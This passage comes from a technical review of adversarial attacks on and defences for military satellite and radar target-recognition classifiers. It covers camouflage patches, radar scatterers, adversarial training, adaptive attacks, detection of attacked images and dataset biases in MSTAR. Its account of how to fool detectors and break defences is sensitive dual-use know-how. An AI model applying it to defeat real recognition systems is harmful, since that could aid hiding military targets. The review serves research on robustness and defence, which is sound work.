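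Experiments with model aircraft do not establish whether the patterns would fool a detector on real satellite images. They reproduce the viewing angle and the printer's errors fairly well, but not the haze between a satellite and the ground. The photographs can also be too sharp. On a 1:100 model, a 30-centimetre satellite pixel corresponds to three millimetres, and an ordinary camera at close range records far finer detail. Researchers could correct for this by blurring the photographs to satellite resolution before running the detector. A better test would be to place a full-size calculated pattern and a random one on the same airfield and photograph both from a commercial satellite.

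In one respect, it is easier to hide a car from a satellite than from a drone. A satellite may take only one picture on each pass, so the patch would have to work only once per pass. A drone films continuously, so a car that the patch hides in nine frames out of ten will still be detected two or three times per second, if the failures are evenly spread.

### Radar and optical images together

Adding radar to an optical system should help against a printed patch. Paper a fraction of a millimetre thick hardly affects a radar wave three centimetres long, so a car with a patch on its roof would keep nearly all of its radar echo. A metal reflector placed to confuse the radar would appear in the photograph as an unexplained object.

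The one-pixel test on paired land-cover images by Sun and colleagues gives reason not to rely on combining the two sensors if an attacker can edit both files. The attack left accuracy at about 31% on the optical images and 42% on the radar images. These are separate results for each sensor, but they limit what a combined system could achieve by choosing between the two answers. The share of images on which at least one sensor was right must lie between 42% and 73%. A system could reach 73% only if the two sensors were never right on the same image and it always chose the correct answer when there was one.

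If an attack, such as a physical patch, affects only the optical image, the radar classifier keeps its original accuracy. Whether the combined system also does depends on its design. A system that compares separate answers from the two sensors can at least flag disagreements for an analyst to review. A network that merges the two images early gives a single answer, and a strong enough change in the optical image may outweigh correct evidence from the radar.

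Researchers are also working on attacks against more than one type of sensor. In 2024, Wei Xingxing and colleagues published a single patch meant to work in both visible and infrared images. A patch for both visible light and radar would be harder to make, because the printed colours and the radar reflections would need separate materials that do not interfere with each other. In the author notes to the review by Ruan and colleagues, Li Haifeng of Central South University lists attacks on radar, optical and infrared recognition, and defences against them, among his research interests.

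### Large pretrained models

Li's list also includes foundation models for remote sensing, some of which combine images with language. These general-purpose models learn from very large collections of images, often without labels, and users then adapt them to tasks such as finding aircraft. The patch experiments described above all used conventional detectors, most of them several years old, so their results do not necessarily apply to foundation models.

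Wide use of the same few models could help an attacker. Du and colleagues defend their white-box assumption partly by arguing that an operator may use an open-source detector, and a publicly released foundation model would give an attacker similar access. Adapting the model changes some of its weights, so the attacker would have a close surrogate instead of an exact copy. The Xi'an patches lost only about ten points when transferred between detectors with quite different designs, and two systems built on the same model might share even more weaknesses.

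Broader training could also make a model harder to fool, if it learns to recognise an aircraft in many surroundings and relies less on any one cue. Tests of this would need more than one kind of patch, because Swin Transformer kept 74% of its average precision with a patch on the aircraft, among the best results of the ten detectors, but only 58% with a patch beside it. To measure the risk from a shared base model, researchers could calculate patches on a released model and try them on versions that different teams have adapted with their own images.

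## Training classifiers to resist attack

The most common way to make a classifier harder to fool is to attack it while it is still learning. Adversarial training repeats two steps for each batch of training images. First, with the weights held fixed, the developer searches for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The developer then adds that perturbation to the images and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the altered images their correct labels. As a formula, the method solves

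minimise, over θ, the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

where θ holds the model's weights and the average runs over the training images x and their labels y. The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation around it is ordinary training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers usually run PGD for a few steps and treat the result as the worst case. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training with 20 PGD steps takes roughly 21 times as much computation as ordinary training. "Fast" versions take a single step, but the model may learn to resist only weak attacks.

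Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *ARMOR*, a University of Southern California study, that adversarial training also often needs a wider or deeper network, which is a problem for a small satellite with little computing power. They train a large network with PGD, then remove the channels whose removal saves the most hardware for the least loss of robustness. The pruned networks were up to 18.3 times smaller and kept their accuracy under PGD within a set tolerance.

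Gao and colleagues report two possible explanations for why adversarial training works. The altered images may act as extra training data, or they may lead the model to rely more on features of the whole image, which local noise disturbs less. Gao and colleagues also describe a 2020 paper by Inkawhich and colleagues in which adversarial training improved recognition of SAR images with random noise or phase errors. Developers might therefore want to use it even if they don't expect an attack.

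### Two ways of training A-ConvNet

Peng and colleagues used their scattering-model attack, SMGAA, as the inner step of adversarial training. To limit the computation needed for training, they shortened the search to 20 steps with one candidate arrangement of three scatterers per image. They trained another copy of A-ConvNet on PGD attacks for comparison. The table gives each network's accuracy.

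| Test images | No defence | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD, up to four grey levels | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Each defence worked only against the type of attack used in training. Training on PGD gave almost no protection against scatterers, and training on scatterers made the network much easier to fool with PGD. Training on three scatterers also helped against one or two, and it worked reasonably well against a more thorough search than the one used in training.

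It is unclear why the scatterer-trained network became weaker under PGD. Perhaps it learned to rely less on isolated bright spots and more on faint detail, which PGD alters across the whole image. A simple test would be to blur clean images. If the network depends on fine detail, blurring should reduce its accuracy more than the undefended network's.

Neither defence gains much against an attacker who can choose the more effective of the two methods. The undefended network's worst result is 8.1%, compared with 13.4% for the network trained on scatterers and 10.9% for the one trained on PGD. The scatterer defence is more useful if the operator can keep intruders away from the image files, because someone placing reflectors in a field cannot produce a PGD pattern. However, Peng and colleagues added their scatterers to finished images, so the 46.3% does not measure how well the network would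 cope with real reflectors.

One remedy is to train on both attacks. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions training on many kinds of perturbation as one response to unfamiliar attacks. However, adversarial training still generalises poorly to perturbations that the developer did not generate for training. It is also already slow, and adding more attacks makes it slower.

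When three scatterers caused a misclassification, the defended network gave the wrong class an average probability of 80.7%, compared with 91.0% for the undefended network. An operator who relied on low confidence as a warning would still miss many of the errors.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. It is a much harder test than a standard attack, because a defence can block the attacker's usual method without making the classifier's decisions more stable.

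Gao and colleagues describe a defence that converts every image to pure black and white before classification, which worked well on handwritten digits. If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, brightening a pixel from 0.20 to 0.21 doesn't change the output. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD cannot use it to find a direction. But brightening a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 turns it from black to white, a change fifty times larger. An attacker who knows about the filter can look for such pixels, or replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve when calculating the gradient.

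Researchers call this gradient masking. Randomness can have a similar effect because the gradient changes each time the attacker calculates it, but averaging over many runs restores a usable gradient. Attackers can also calculate the perturbation on an undefended surrogate model and use it against the defended classifier.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on such misleading gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Two years later Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Many of those attacks targeted only one part of the defence or maximised a loss that the defence made uninformative. Breaking one's own defence takes effort, and a designer has little incentive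 to keep trying after the first few attempts fail.

Adversarial training adds no filter or other component, so the basic adaptive attack recalculates the perturbation on the trained weights. Gao and colleagues write that adversarially trained models cannot withstand a "second attack", which appears to mean this kind of recalculation. The A-ConvNet results suggest that this is too sweeping, because the PGD-trained network kept 86.5% accuracy under PGD attacks that Peng and colleagues almost certainly recalculated for it. Three scatterers made that network misclassify 89% of the images, whereas scatterers calculated on one network had fooled other networks only 25.7% of the time. A stronger attack would use more steps, several starting points and a larger limit than four grey levels.

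### Learning robust features without labels

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean images. When a team at NUDT applied it to ResNet18, accuracy on clean MSTAR images fell from 97.65% to 86.23%, a much larger loss than Peng and colleagues found with A-ConvNet. Adversarial training also needs many labelled images, which are scarce for radar. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* (2021) presents the team's alternative, which begins training without labels.

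The method uses two networks that each turn an image into a list of numbers describing its features. The target network receives a copy of the image with a random crop, flip, blur or similar alteration. The online network receives the original image plus a perturbation, calculated to make its description as different as possible from the target network's. Training then adjusts the online network to bring the two descriptions back together:

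minimise, over θ, the average of [ max ‖u(t(x)) − v_θ(x + δ)‖² over δ ]

Here t is the random alteration, u and v_θ are the descriptions from the target and online networks, scaled to length 1, and δ stays within the usual size limit. The squared distance is 0 when the descriptions match and 4 when they point in opposite directions. The two-step loop is the same as before, except that a mismatch between descriptions replaces the wrong label. After each step, the target network's new weights are 99% of their old values plus 1% of the online network's, so they change slowly.

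The resulting network extracts features of a vehicle but cannot classify it, so the team then trained it further on labelled images. The method therefore still needs labels, but fewer of them. When only 10% of the labelled data was available, ordinary adversarial training sharply reduced accuracy on clean images, while this kind of pretraining did better on both clean and attacked images.

Using all the data, the team reports that robust accuracy rose by 78.90 points over an undefended model, while clean accuracy fell by 2.56 points. The new method was 4.24 points more accurate on clean images than TRADES, a form of adversarial training that lets the developer set the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but only 0.05 points more accurate under PGD. Ordinary adversarial training was steadier as the attack grew stronger, and combining it with the new method worked best.

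The robust accuracies are hard to interpret, however, because the team calculated every test perturbation on the undefended classifier, so the attacker never adapted to the defence. When Peng Bowen's team moved PGD patterns from a ResNet-18 to other undefended networks, the fooling rate fell by about 48 points. In the 2021 test, replacing one ordinary network with another would have looked like a gain of that size. Some of the 78.90 points may reflect the same effect.

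The paper warns that many defences create a false sense of robustness by masking gradients. Its tests used a wide range of attacks, including some that need no gradient, but they could not expose weaknesses specific to the defended network. The team has released its code, so other researchers could recalculate the attacks using the defended network's weights.

The study also argues that a model robust to PGD should resist other attacks. The claim held fairly well for the attacks tested, but the A-ConvNet results were a clear exception. PGD training protects against changes up to a certain size anywhere in the image, and a bright scatterer exceeds that limit at a few pixels.

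### Networks that rely on the background

Other researchers study which parts of an image a classifier uses. *SAR-BagNet* (2022), from the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, presents the network that later guided the placement of the simulated corner reflectors. The network scores small patches of an image separately and combines the scores, so researchers can map how much each patch contributed to the classification. With an ordinary deep network, they have to estimate the contributions afterwards.

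Gao and colleagues describe a follow-up, SAR-AD-BagNet, that applied this approach to defence. Its developers found that the background contributed heavily to the classification of SAR images, while an adversarially trained network concentrated on the vehicle. TRADES also reduced the new design's accuracy less than that of other networks. The heat maps in the NUDT study of self-supervised learning similarly show defended networks concentrating on the core of the image. In 2026, *SRAW-Attack* still names reliance on the background as a cause of poor robustness.

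This may explain part of why PGD training works. A tank seven metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers roughly a tenth of an A-ConvNet chip, so a PGD attacker has far fewer useful pixels if the network ignores the surrounding grass. But SMGAA puts its scatterers on the vehicle and its shadow, so focusing on the target doesn't remove them. This fits the PGD-trained network's poor result against SMGAA.

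Gao and colleagues report that SAR-AD-BagNet was tested against FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, but they do not mention an adaptive test in their summary. They also note that a defence built into a special network structure is difficult to add to widely used models.

In 2021, Wagner, Panati and Brüggenwirth published another structural defence, which replaces the usual output layer with one in which several outputs jointly represent each class. Gao and colleagues list only DeepFool as an attack it can resist. DeepFool makes the smallest change it can find that moves an image across the decision boundary, so even a small shift in that boundary can undo the attack. An attack that pushed the image further into the wrong class would be a more informative test.

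### Defences for range profiles

*A Contrastive-Based Adversarial Training Algorithm for HRRP Target Recognition* (2023) introduced a defence for range profiles weeks after Gao and colleagues listed the lack of one as an open problem. It adds a term to adversarial training that pulls profiles of the same class together and pushes other classes away. This is meant to smooth the boundary between classes, so that a small change in a profile is less likely to cross it. The abstract reports better protection than traditional adversarial training, but gives no figures and doesn't mention an adaptive attack.

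The more detailed claims come from Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026), in *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*. Two of them work at the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute and the third at the National Key Laboratory of Automatic Target Recognition in Changsha. Their system has three stages:

- Fast adversarial training hardens a small convolutional network.
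- A denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and rebuilds it, cleans each profile before classification.
- An anomaly detector checks for signs of an attack after classification.

The team tested the system on 6,000 measured profiles of three types of air target. It reports that the defence cut the attack success rate to 9.2%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and added less than 20% to processing time. Testing on measured data is a strength, and keeping the delay small matters for a radar that has to identify an aircraft quickly.

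Although 9.2% of attacks succeeded, the system may have correctly identified fewer than 90.8% of the attacked profiles. If the anomaly detector rejected a profile, the attack may have counted as a failure even though the operator received no identification. That outcome might satisfy an enemy who only wants to avoid recognition. The test also covered only three classes, so it doesn't show how the system would behave with a larger library of aircraft.

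Shen and colleagues tested their system with FGSM, PGD and a transfer attack, and they don't mention an adaptive attack in their abstract. An adaptive attack would calculate the gradient through the autoencoder and classifier together and add a penalty for triggering the detector. A system with three stages may be harder to attack than a single network, but the stages can share a weakness. If the autoencoder preserves a perturbation as though it were a real feature of the aircraft, the perturbation will reach the classifier intact, and the detector may not flag the result.

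### Rebuilding the image before classifying it

Several newer defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to remove the perturbation before classification. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy images back into clean ones. The defence adds random noise to a suspect image to mask the attacker's pattern, then removes the noise step by step. One model trained on clean images can counter several attacks, so the developer does not need to predict which one the attacker will use.

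*Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, notes that cleaning only the pixels can leave traces that grow as the image passes through the classifier, so its method also corrects the network's internal features. Both methods work better against faint patterns than strong ones. To hide a scatterer as bright as the brightest point on a tank, the defence would have to add so much noise that the tank's own scattering centres would disappear too.

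Researchers at the same university published a method specifically for SAR in February 2026. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* first finds the strongest scattering points on the target and uses their arrangement to guide feature extraction. It then rebuilds the image with a variational autoencoder trained to isolate information about the class and discard the rest. The reasoning is that a perturbation may change many pixel values but leave the layout of the strong points mostly unchanged.

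On MSTAR, the method kept accuracy above 90% under weak perturbations and above 60% under stronger ones. It makes good use of how radar images work, but it may also give attackers a new opening, because SMGAA and the simulated corner reflectors add strong scattering points, which this defence treats as reliable. The abstract does not mention testing against such attacks or against an attack calculated through the whole system. Both tests would be worth running before anyone compares the 60% with the 46.3% that Peng and colleagues obtained against scatterers.

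### Why defences need the harder test

Researchers studying attacks now assume that the attacker knows less. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems' Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA*, despite its title, describes a way to improve attacks computed entirely on simulated images by an attacker who can't see even the victim model's outputs. The Adelaide team tested its reflectors from unknown directions and compared them with random arrangements.

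Su and colleagues also adjusted their attack to six defence strategies. The strategies are named after attack methods such as FGSM and PGD, so they presumably involve training on those attacks. When the attacker chose the best compromise between damage and visibility for each defence, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 19.90% and 28.81%. The strongest defence forced the attacker to use a fainter pattern, but the classifier still mislabelled most images.

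Few of the defence studies have tried as hard to strengthen the attacks they test against. Peng and colleagues appear to have recalculated their attacks on the defended networks. Wickramasinghe and colleagues also measured robustness by running PGD on the trained model, though they used PGD in training too. The self-supervised study used perturbations calculated for a different model, and there is no sign of an adaptive test in the 2026 abstracts on range profiles and scattering-guided filtering.

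This difference matters because a defence's measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. Results in attack papers are also limited, because most measure fooling rates on undefended networks. A 90% rate against an ordinary A-ConvNet may be a poor guide to the rate against a hardened one.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues recommended a few quick checks that would expose many weak tests of a defence. An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as one with a single step, and a white-box attack should do at least as much as a transfer attack. Accuracy should also fall to nearly zero when the attacker may change every pixel by any amount. If accuracy stays high, the attack is broken, because an attacker with that much freedom could replace a picture of a tank with a picture of a truck.

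## Detecting attacked images

A system can also leave its classifier unchanged and run a separate test that scores each image and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Unflagged images keep the classifier's label, and an analyst or another sensor can check the rest. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images, so a detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Many papers also give the AUROC, the chance that a random attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

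### What the score measures

*Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) compares several detection scores on MSTAR and proposes a new one. The team works at NUDT and includes Gao, the lead author of the 2023 review.

Two of the older scores use the network's internal features, the numbers it computes before its final layer. The Mahalanobis detector, from 2018, measures how unusual these are for the class that the network has chosen:

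M(x) = (v − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − μ)

Here v is the image's list of features, μ is the average list for that class in the training data, and C is the covariance, which measures how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 3. A deviation of 3 from the average adds 9 to the score if it occurs in the first feature, but 1 if it occurs in the second.

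The local intrinsic dimensionality detector, also from 2018, compares the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours among a sample of training images. It gives the image a high score if most of these neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one, which is typical of a space with many dimensions. The method is based on the assumption that attacks push images into regions where this score is high.

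A cheaper test looks only at the output and flags images on which the network has low confidence. It misses attacks that produce a confident wrong answer. Zhang Zhiwei's team at NUDT instead used the energy,

E(x) = −log Σ exp(fᵢ(x))

where fᵢ(x) is the raw score for class i, before the network converts scores to probabilities. The highest score dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly minus that score. If one class scores 12 and the other nine score 2, the network is 99.96% confident and the energy is about −12. If the scores are 8 and −2, the confidence is the same, because the lead is still 10, but the energy rises to about −8. An energy test can therefore flag some confident errors that a confidence test would pass.

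The team interprets high energy as a sign that an image is unlikely given the training data. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because adding the same number to all ten scores shifts the energy without changing the loss. The case for the method therefore depends on the energy gap the team measured between clean and attacked images.

### How well the energy detector worked

The basic detector leaves the classifier alone and sets the threshold so that 95% of clean validation images pass. A second version changes the classifier's weights slightly, using the loss

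L_CE + λ [ max(0, E(x_clean) − E_low) + max(0, E_high − E(x_adv)) ]

L_CE is the cross-entropy, which preserves accuracy on clean images. The bracketed term penalises clean images with energy above E_low and attacked images with energy below E_high. These limits are the average energies of the two groups before the adjustment. The weight λ was 0.1.

The team tested both versions on ResNet34, VGG16 and DenseNet121 against FGSM, DeepFool, the Carlini and Wagner attack, and BIM, an iterative form of FGSM. The basic detector beat the confidence test by 10% on average, in both AUROC and the share of attacks detected. The adjusted version beat the feature-distance tests in most cases, especially when the attack changed only the area around the vehicle. The team left out attacks that succeeded less than 10% of the time because those attacks produced too few images for the adjustment. This suggests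 that the team trained the detector on the same kind of attack they tested it on.

The exception was BIM, which the energy detectors worked against only when the attack had to stay close to the vehicle. The team suggests that BIM's repeated steps produce images more like the training data. The formula offers a simpler explanation. DeepFool stops just after the label changes, when no class has a very high score, so the energy is high. BIM can keep raising the wrong class's score, which brings the energy back down, but it can't raise the score as much when restricted to a small area.

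The team also tried an adaptive attack that penalised high energy, and reported that its success rate fell below 10%. This is weak evidence, because the penalty can work against the attack. While the network still recognises the vehicle, raising the true class's score is an easy way to lower the energy. Under the published formula, the attack raises that score whenever the network is more than about 91% confident in the right answer. The team claims only a preliminary ability to resist adaptive attacks.

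### Changes confined to the vehicle

An attacker who wants to use real objects will try to keep the perturbation on or near the vehicle. Zhang Zhiwei's team therefore compared attacks on the whole 128 by 128 chip with attacks limited to a 64 by 64 box, to the vehicle and its shadow, or to the vehicle alone. As the area shrank, the internal features stayed closer to normal, so the AUROC of the feature-distance tests fell, by nearly 20% in the worst case. The AUROC of the output-based scores fell less.

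This is partly because there is less perturbation to find. A tank seven metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 600 pixels, or 4% of the chip. Changing every pixel in the chip by eight grey levels gives an L2 norm of 4.0, while the same change on the tank alone gives 0.77. Restricting the perturbation to the vehicle also generally lowered the attacks' success rates, most of all for DeepFool, although the Carlini and Wagner attack still worked fairly often.

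Another study by Zhang Zhiwei's team found that detection gets worse as the perturbation shrinks, according to Gao and colleagues. A follow-up attributed poor detection to overlap between the features of clean and attacked images, and added a training term, based on rotated and noisy copies of each image, to separate them. In the energy study, every detector did worse against fainter perturbations on ResNet34, but the energy scores held steady on DenseNet121. If effective perturbations of SAR images have to be fairly visible, as *SRAW-Attack* reports, an attacker may not be able to make them faint enough to be much harder to detect.

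### Disagreement between sampled networks

The American study *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* tested detection on added scatterers, which cover little of the image but can be bright. It uses a Bayesian neural network, which stores a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. The system classifies an image several times, drawing new weights each time, and calculates

U(x) = H(average of the pᵢ) − average of the H(pᵢ)

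where pᵢ is the list of class probabilities from run i and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose half the runs are certain that a vehicle is a T-72 and half are certain that it is a BMP-2. The average is then an even split with an entropy of 0.69, each run has an entropy of zero, and U is 0.69. If every run gives an even split, U is zero. The score therefore measures disagreement between runs, which should be high for images unlike those in training.

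The researchers attacked three networks with one, two or three scatterers on the vehicle, using the method that Ye and colleagues had published the year before. Each test used 500 clean and 500 attacked MSTAR images. The detector caught 81% to 92% of the attacked images at a 20% false-alarm rate and 66% to 86% at a 10% rate. These figures are little help in comparing it with the NUDT detector, which faced different attacks and used a threshold meant to allow only 5% false alarms. The American study also did not test an attack designed to keep the disagreement low.

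After an alarm, the system marks the pixels that most influenced the classification, to show an analyst where the scatterers might be. With 50 pixels marked, it found 81% to 91% of the scatterers when the attack used one scatterer, but only 55% to 67% when it used three. The researchers measured this only on attacked images. If a clean image set off a false alarm, the system would still mark 50 pixels, probably including parts of the vehicle itself, which might make the alarm look more convincing.

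### How many alarms would be real

Half the images in the American test were attacked, a far higher share than one would normally expect in a surveillance system. Suppose the system processes 10,000 images and 1% of them are attacked. A detector that catches 80% of attacked images and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones would flag 80 of the 100 attacked images and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 80 of the 2,060 alarms, or about 4%, would be real. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of attacked images.

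| Share of images attacked | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 10% | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,998 | 0.4% |

A stricter limit on false alarms helps, but not enough. If 1% of images were attacked, 6% to 8% of the American detector's alarms would be real at a 10% false-alarm rate. At a 5% rate, only 17% of alarms would be real even if a detector caught every attack. A detector that caught 80% of attacks would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% for half its alarms to be real. At that rate, a test with 500 clean images would produce about four false alarms, too few to measure the rate well.

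The detector could still help analysts prioritize images. An analyst who checked only the flagged images would review about a fifth of the total and find four fifths of the attacks. Among the unflagged images, the share of attacked ones would fall from 1% to 0.25%. But a system that discarded every flagged image would lose a fifth of the unattacked images.

Wang, Zhang and Chen report a detection rate of at least 95.73% in *A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique for SAR Image Classification*. Their method, from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, first checks for differences in the image's spatial frequencies, which separate fine detail from broad shapes. It then checks the remaining images with an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one. The abstract gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many alarms would be real. The frequency test may also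 be weaker against scatterers, which look more like genuine radar reflections than pixel noise does.

In *DoFA*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) look for changes in how much each feature contributes to the network's answer. They reason that noise too faint to see can still change the features inside the model.

### Attacks and unknown vehicles

In use, a classifier trained on ten vehicles will be shown others, which, like attacks, can produce unusual features, high energy and disagreement between runs. Gao and colleagues therefore list distinguishing attacks from unknown vehicles as an open problem. The difficulty arises partly because the Mahalanobis detector was designed to find both attacks and unfamiliar images, and other researchers had used energy to find unfamiliar images before the NUDT team applied it to SAR attacks.

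*Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes similar methods for finding unknown radar targets. Some set a threshold on an output score, while others compare the features of test and training images or measure how badly a network rebuilds the image. An attacked image could also fail any of these tests. In work on ordinary photographs, *Energy-Shaped Manifold Projections Enable Adversarial Detection* trains a network to give attacked images high energy and uses a class left out of training to represent unfamiliar images. If both kinds of image get high energy, the score alone cannot separate them.

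Images of unknown vehicles could easily outnumber attacked images. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 images show unknown vehicles and the detector flags 80% of them. Even if it never flagged a clean image of a known vehicle, it would raise 400 alarms for unknown vehicles and 80 for attacks, so only 17% of its alarms would be for attacks.

Gao and colleagues suggest distinguishing attacked vehicles from unknown ones by comparing an image's position among the training features with the label that the model predicts. Only an attacked vehicle's true class is in the training set, so an attacked T-72 might still have some features close to those of other T-72s even though the network classifies it as a BMP-2. The attack would be harder to detect this way if it had moved all the features towards the wrong class.

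Detection also cannot recover the true class of a vehicle in an image it correctly flags as attacked, so Gao and colleagues treat it as one component of a recognition system.

### Cleaning the image before classification

Input cleaning, unlike detection, aims to recover the correct label. Gao and colleagues describe methods that delete random pixels and rebuild the image, or pass it through a network that increases its resolution. These methods work fairly well against perturbations limited by L2 norm, but they lower accuracy on clean images.

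Researchers using diffusion models disagree about how much noise to add before rebuilding an image. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) argues that uniform noise damages normal pixels, while weak noise leaves the attack in place, so it adds strong noise only in the regions the classifier focuses on. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limited robustness and impractical slowness of existing methods to low noise. It adds more noise throughout and uses a correction to keep the result close to the original. Neither method is specific to radar. If SAR classifiers rely heavily on the background, the first method would add much of its strong noise to the grass and might leave scatterers on the vehicle largely untouched.

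*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a University of Arizona system that uses a diffusion model to replace the suspect image with pictures of the same vehicle from other radar angles. The system classifies each picture and takes a majority vote. The table compares this with voting on 100 copies of the original image, each with slight random noise added.

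| Attack on MSTAR images | No defence | Noisy copies | One new view | Ten new views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00% | 99.45% | 85.09% | 94.72% |
| PGD, limit 0.005 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 82.36% | 94.18% |
| SMGAA, one scatterer | 53.94% | 60.27% | 81.45% | 91.63% |
| Ye and colleagues, one scatterer | 59.19% | 62.91% | 82.45% | 90.90% |
| Ye and colleagues, three scatterers | 30.51% | 27.64% | 75.27% | 85.63% |

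The results against scatterers are the most interesting, since a small blur or filter removes much less of a scatterer than of ordinary pixel noise. The PGD test was easier. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, its limit of 0.005 is only 1.3 grey levels, whereas many transfer attacks use 16. The noisy copies differ from the original by about half a grey level, which should hardly matter, yet they raise accuracy on clean images from 90% to 99.45%. This unexplained gain makes small differences between the columns unreliable.

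Brignac and colleagues leave attacks designed against the whole system to future work. Generating ten views also takes much more computation than classifying one image. Because the generator was trained on radar images of a limited set of vehicles, it might redraw an unknown vehicle as one from that set. The votes could then agree on a wrong label, and a detector that examined only the new views would detect nothing unusual. Repeating the experiment with one vehicle type left out of training would show how often this happens.

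## What the experiments say about military systems in the field

No public study appears to describe an attack on a recognition system in military service. Researchers have used published networks and public images, and Lemeire and colleagues note that even the attacks called physical have only been run in simulation. Peng and colleagues point out that a military operator would not offer its recognition system through a cloud service, where outsiders could submit images and study the outputs. A government can test its own system, but it has little reason to publish the weaknesses it finds. Conclusions about fielded systems therefore depend on how closely those systems resemble the classifiers in the experiments and how well the MSTAR images represent those the systems receive.

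### MSTAR's narrow conditions

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a larger data set from NUDT, reports that more than half of all studies of SAR target recognition still use MSTAR. MSTAR's images come from one radar with one polarisation (the orientation of the wave's electric field), and each shows a single vehicle on flat grass. The American team recorded vehicles on three grasslands, but most of the public images show the same one.

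The usual test images also differ little from the training images, since they show the same individual vehicles at an angle only two degrees shallower. The public set has no images of some vehicles at steeper angles, so researchers cannot run the full ten-class test at those angles. Ten types is a small number compared with the 34 in Sandia's identifier.

A classifier is about 99% accurate on MSTAR when the test images closely resemble its training images. Attack studies on MSTAR measure how much calculated changes to such images reduce that accuracy. They do not test networks that already make more errors because the location or viewing angle was not in the training data.

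### What a network can learn from the grass

The ground in MSTAR images also helps identify the vehicle. The height, density and moisture of vegetation affect its radar echo. If one vehicle stood on slightly wetter grass than another in both the training and the test images, a network could tell them apart by the grass.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, traces the first warnings to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues found that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting ground clutter common to the training and test images. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone and reached more than 40% accuracy, four times the accuracy of guessing. Belloni and colleagues tested a classifier trained on whole image chips. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they blanked out the clutter in the test images, and to 27% when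 they blanked out the vehicle.

Shaya repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and trained a separate copy on each kind of masked image. One copy was given images with the central 96 by 96 pixels set to zero, which left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and it still identified 73.3% of the vehicles. Another was given only the central 64 by 64 pixels and identified 98.5%.

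These results are compatible with Belloni's because the two experiments measure different things. Shaya's networks had trained on masked images, so their accuracy shows how much information each region contains. Belloni's classifier had not, so its errors show how much it depended on each region, and perhaps also how much an unfamiliar black area disrupts its classification. Together, the experiments suggest that a network can identify a vehicle from only the part of the image showing the vehicle, but that a network trained on unmasked images also uses the grass.

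Some of the 73.3% accuracy might come from shadows. A vehicle two metres high casts a shadow about 40 pixels long in these images, so the mask should hide nearly all of it, but the tip of a taller vehicle's shadow could extend past the mask. Shadows are probably not the main cause, because a smaller mask that left more of them visible raised accuracy only to 74.9%.

### Measuring each region's share

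Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, a study from NUDT, divided each MSTAR chip into target, shadow and clutter and calculated how much each region contributed to the score for the correct class. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let v be the score when only the listed regions are visible and faint noise covers the rest. The contribution of the clutter (C), with T for target and S for shadow, is then

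φ(C) = ⅓ [v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙ [v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙ [v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓ [v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Each bracket is the change in the score when the clutter appears. Averaging over all combinations accounts for regions that are useful only together, such as a vehicle and its shadow. The table gives each region's share of the total.

| Network | Clutter | Target | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% |
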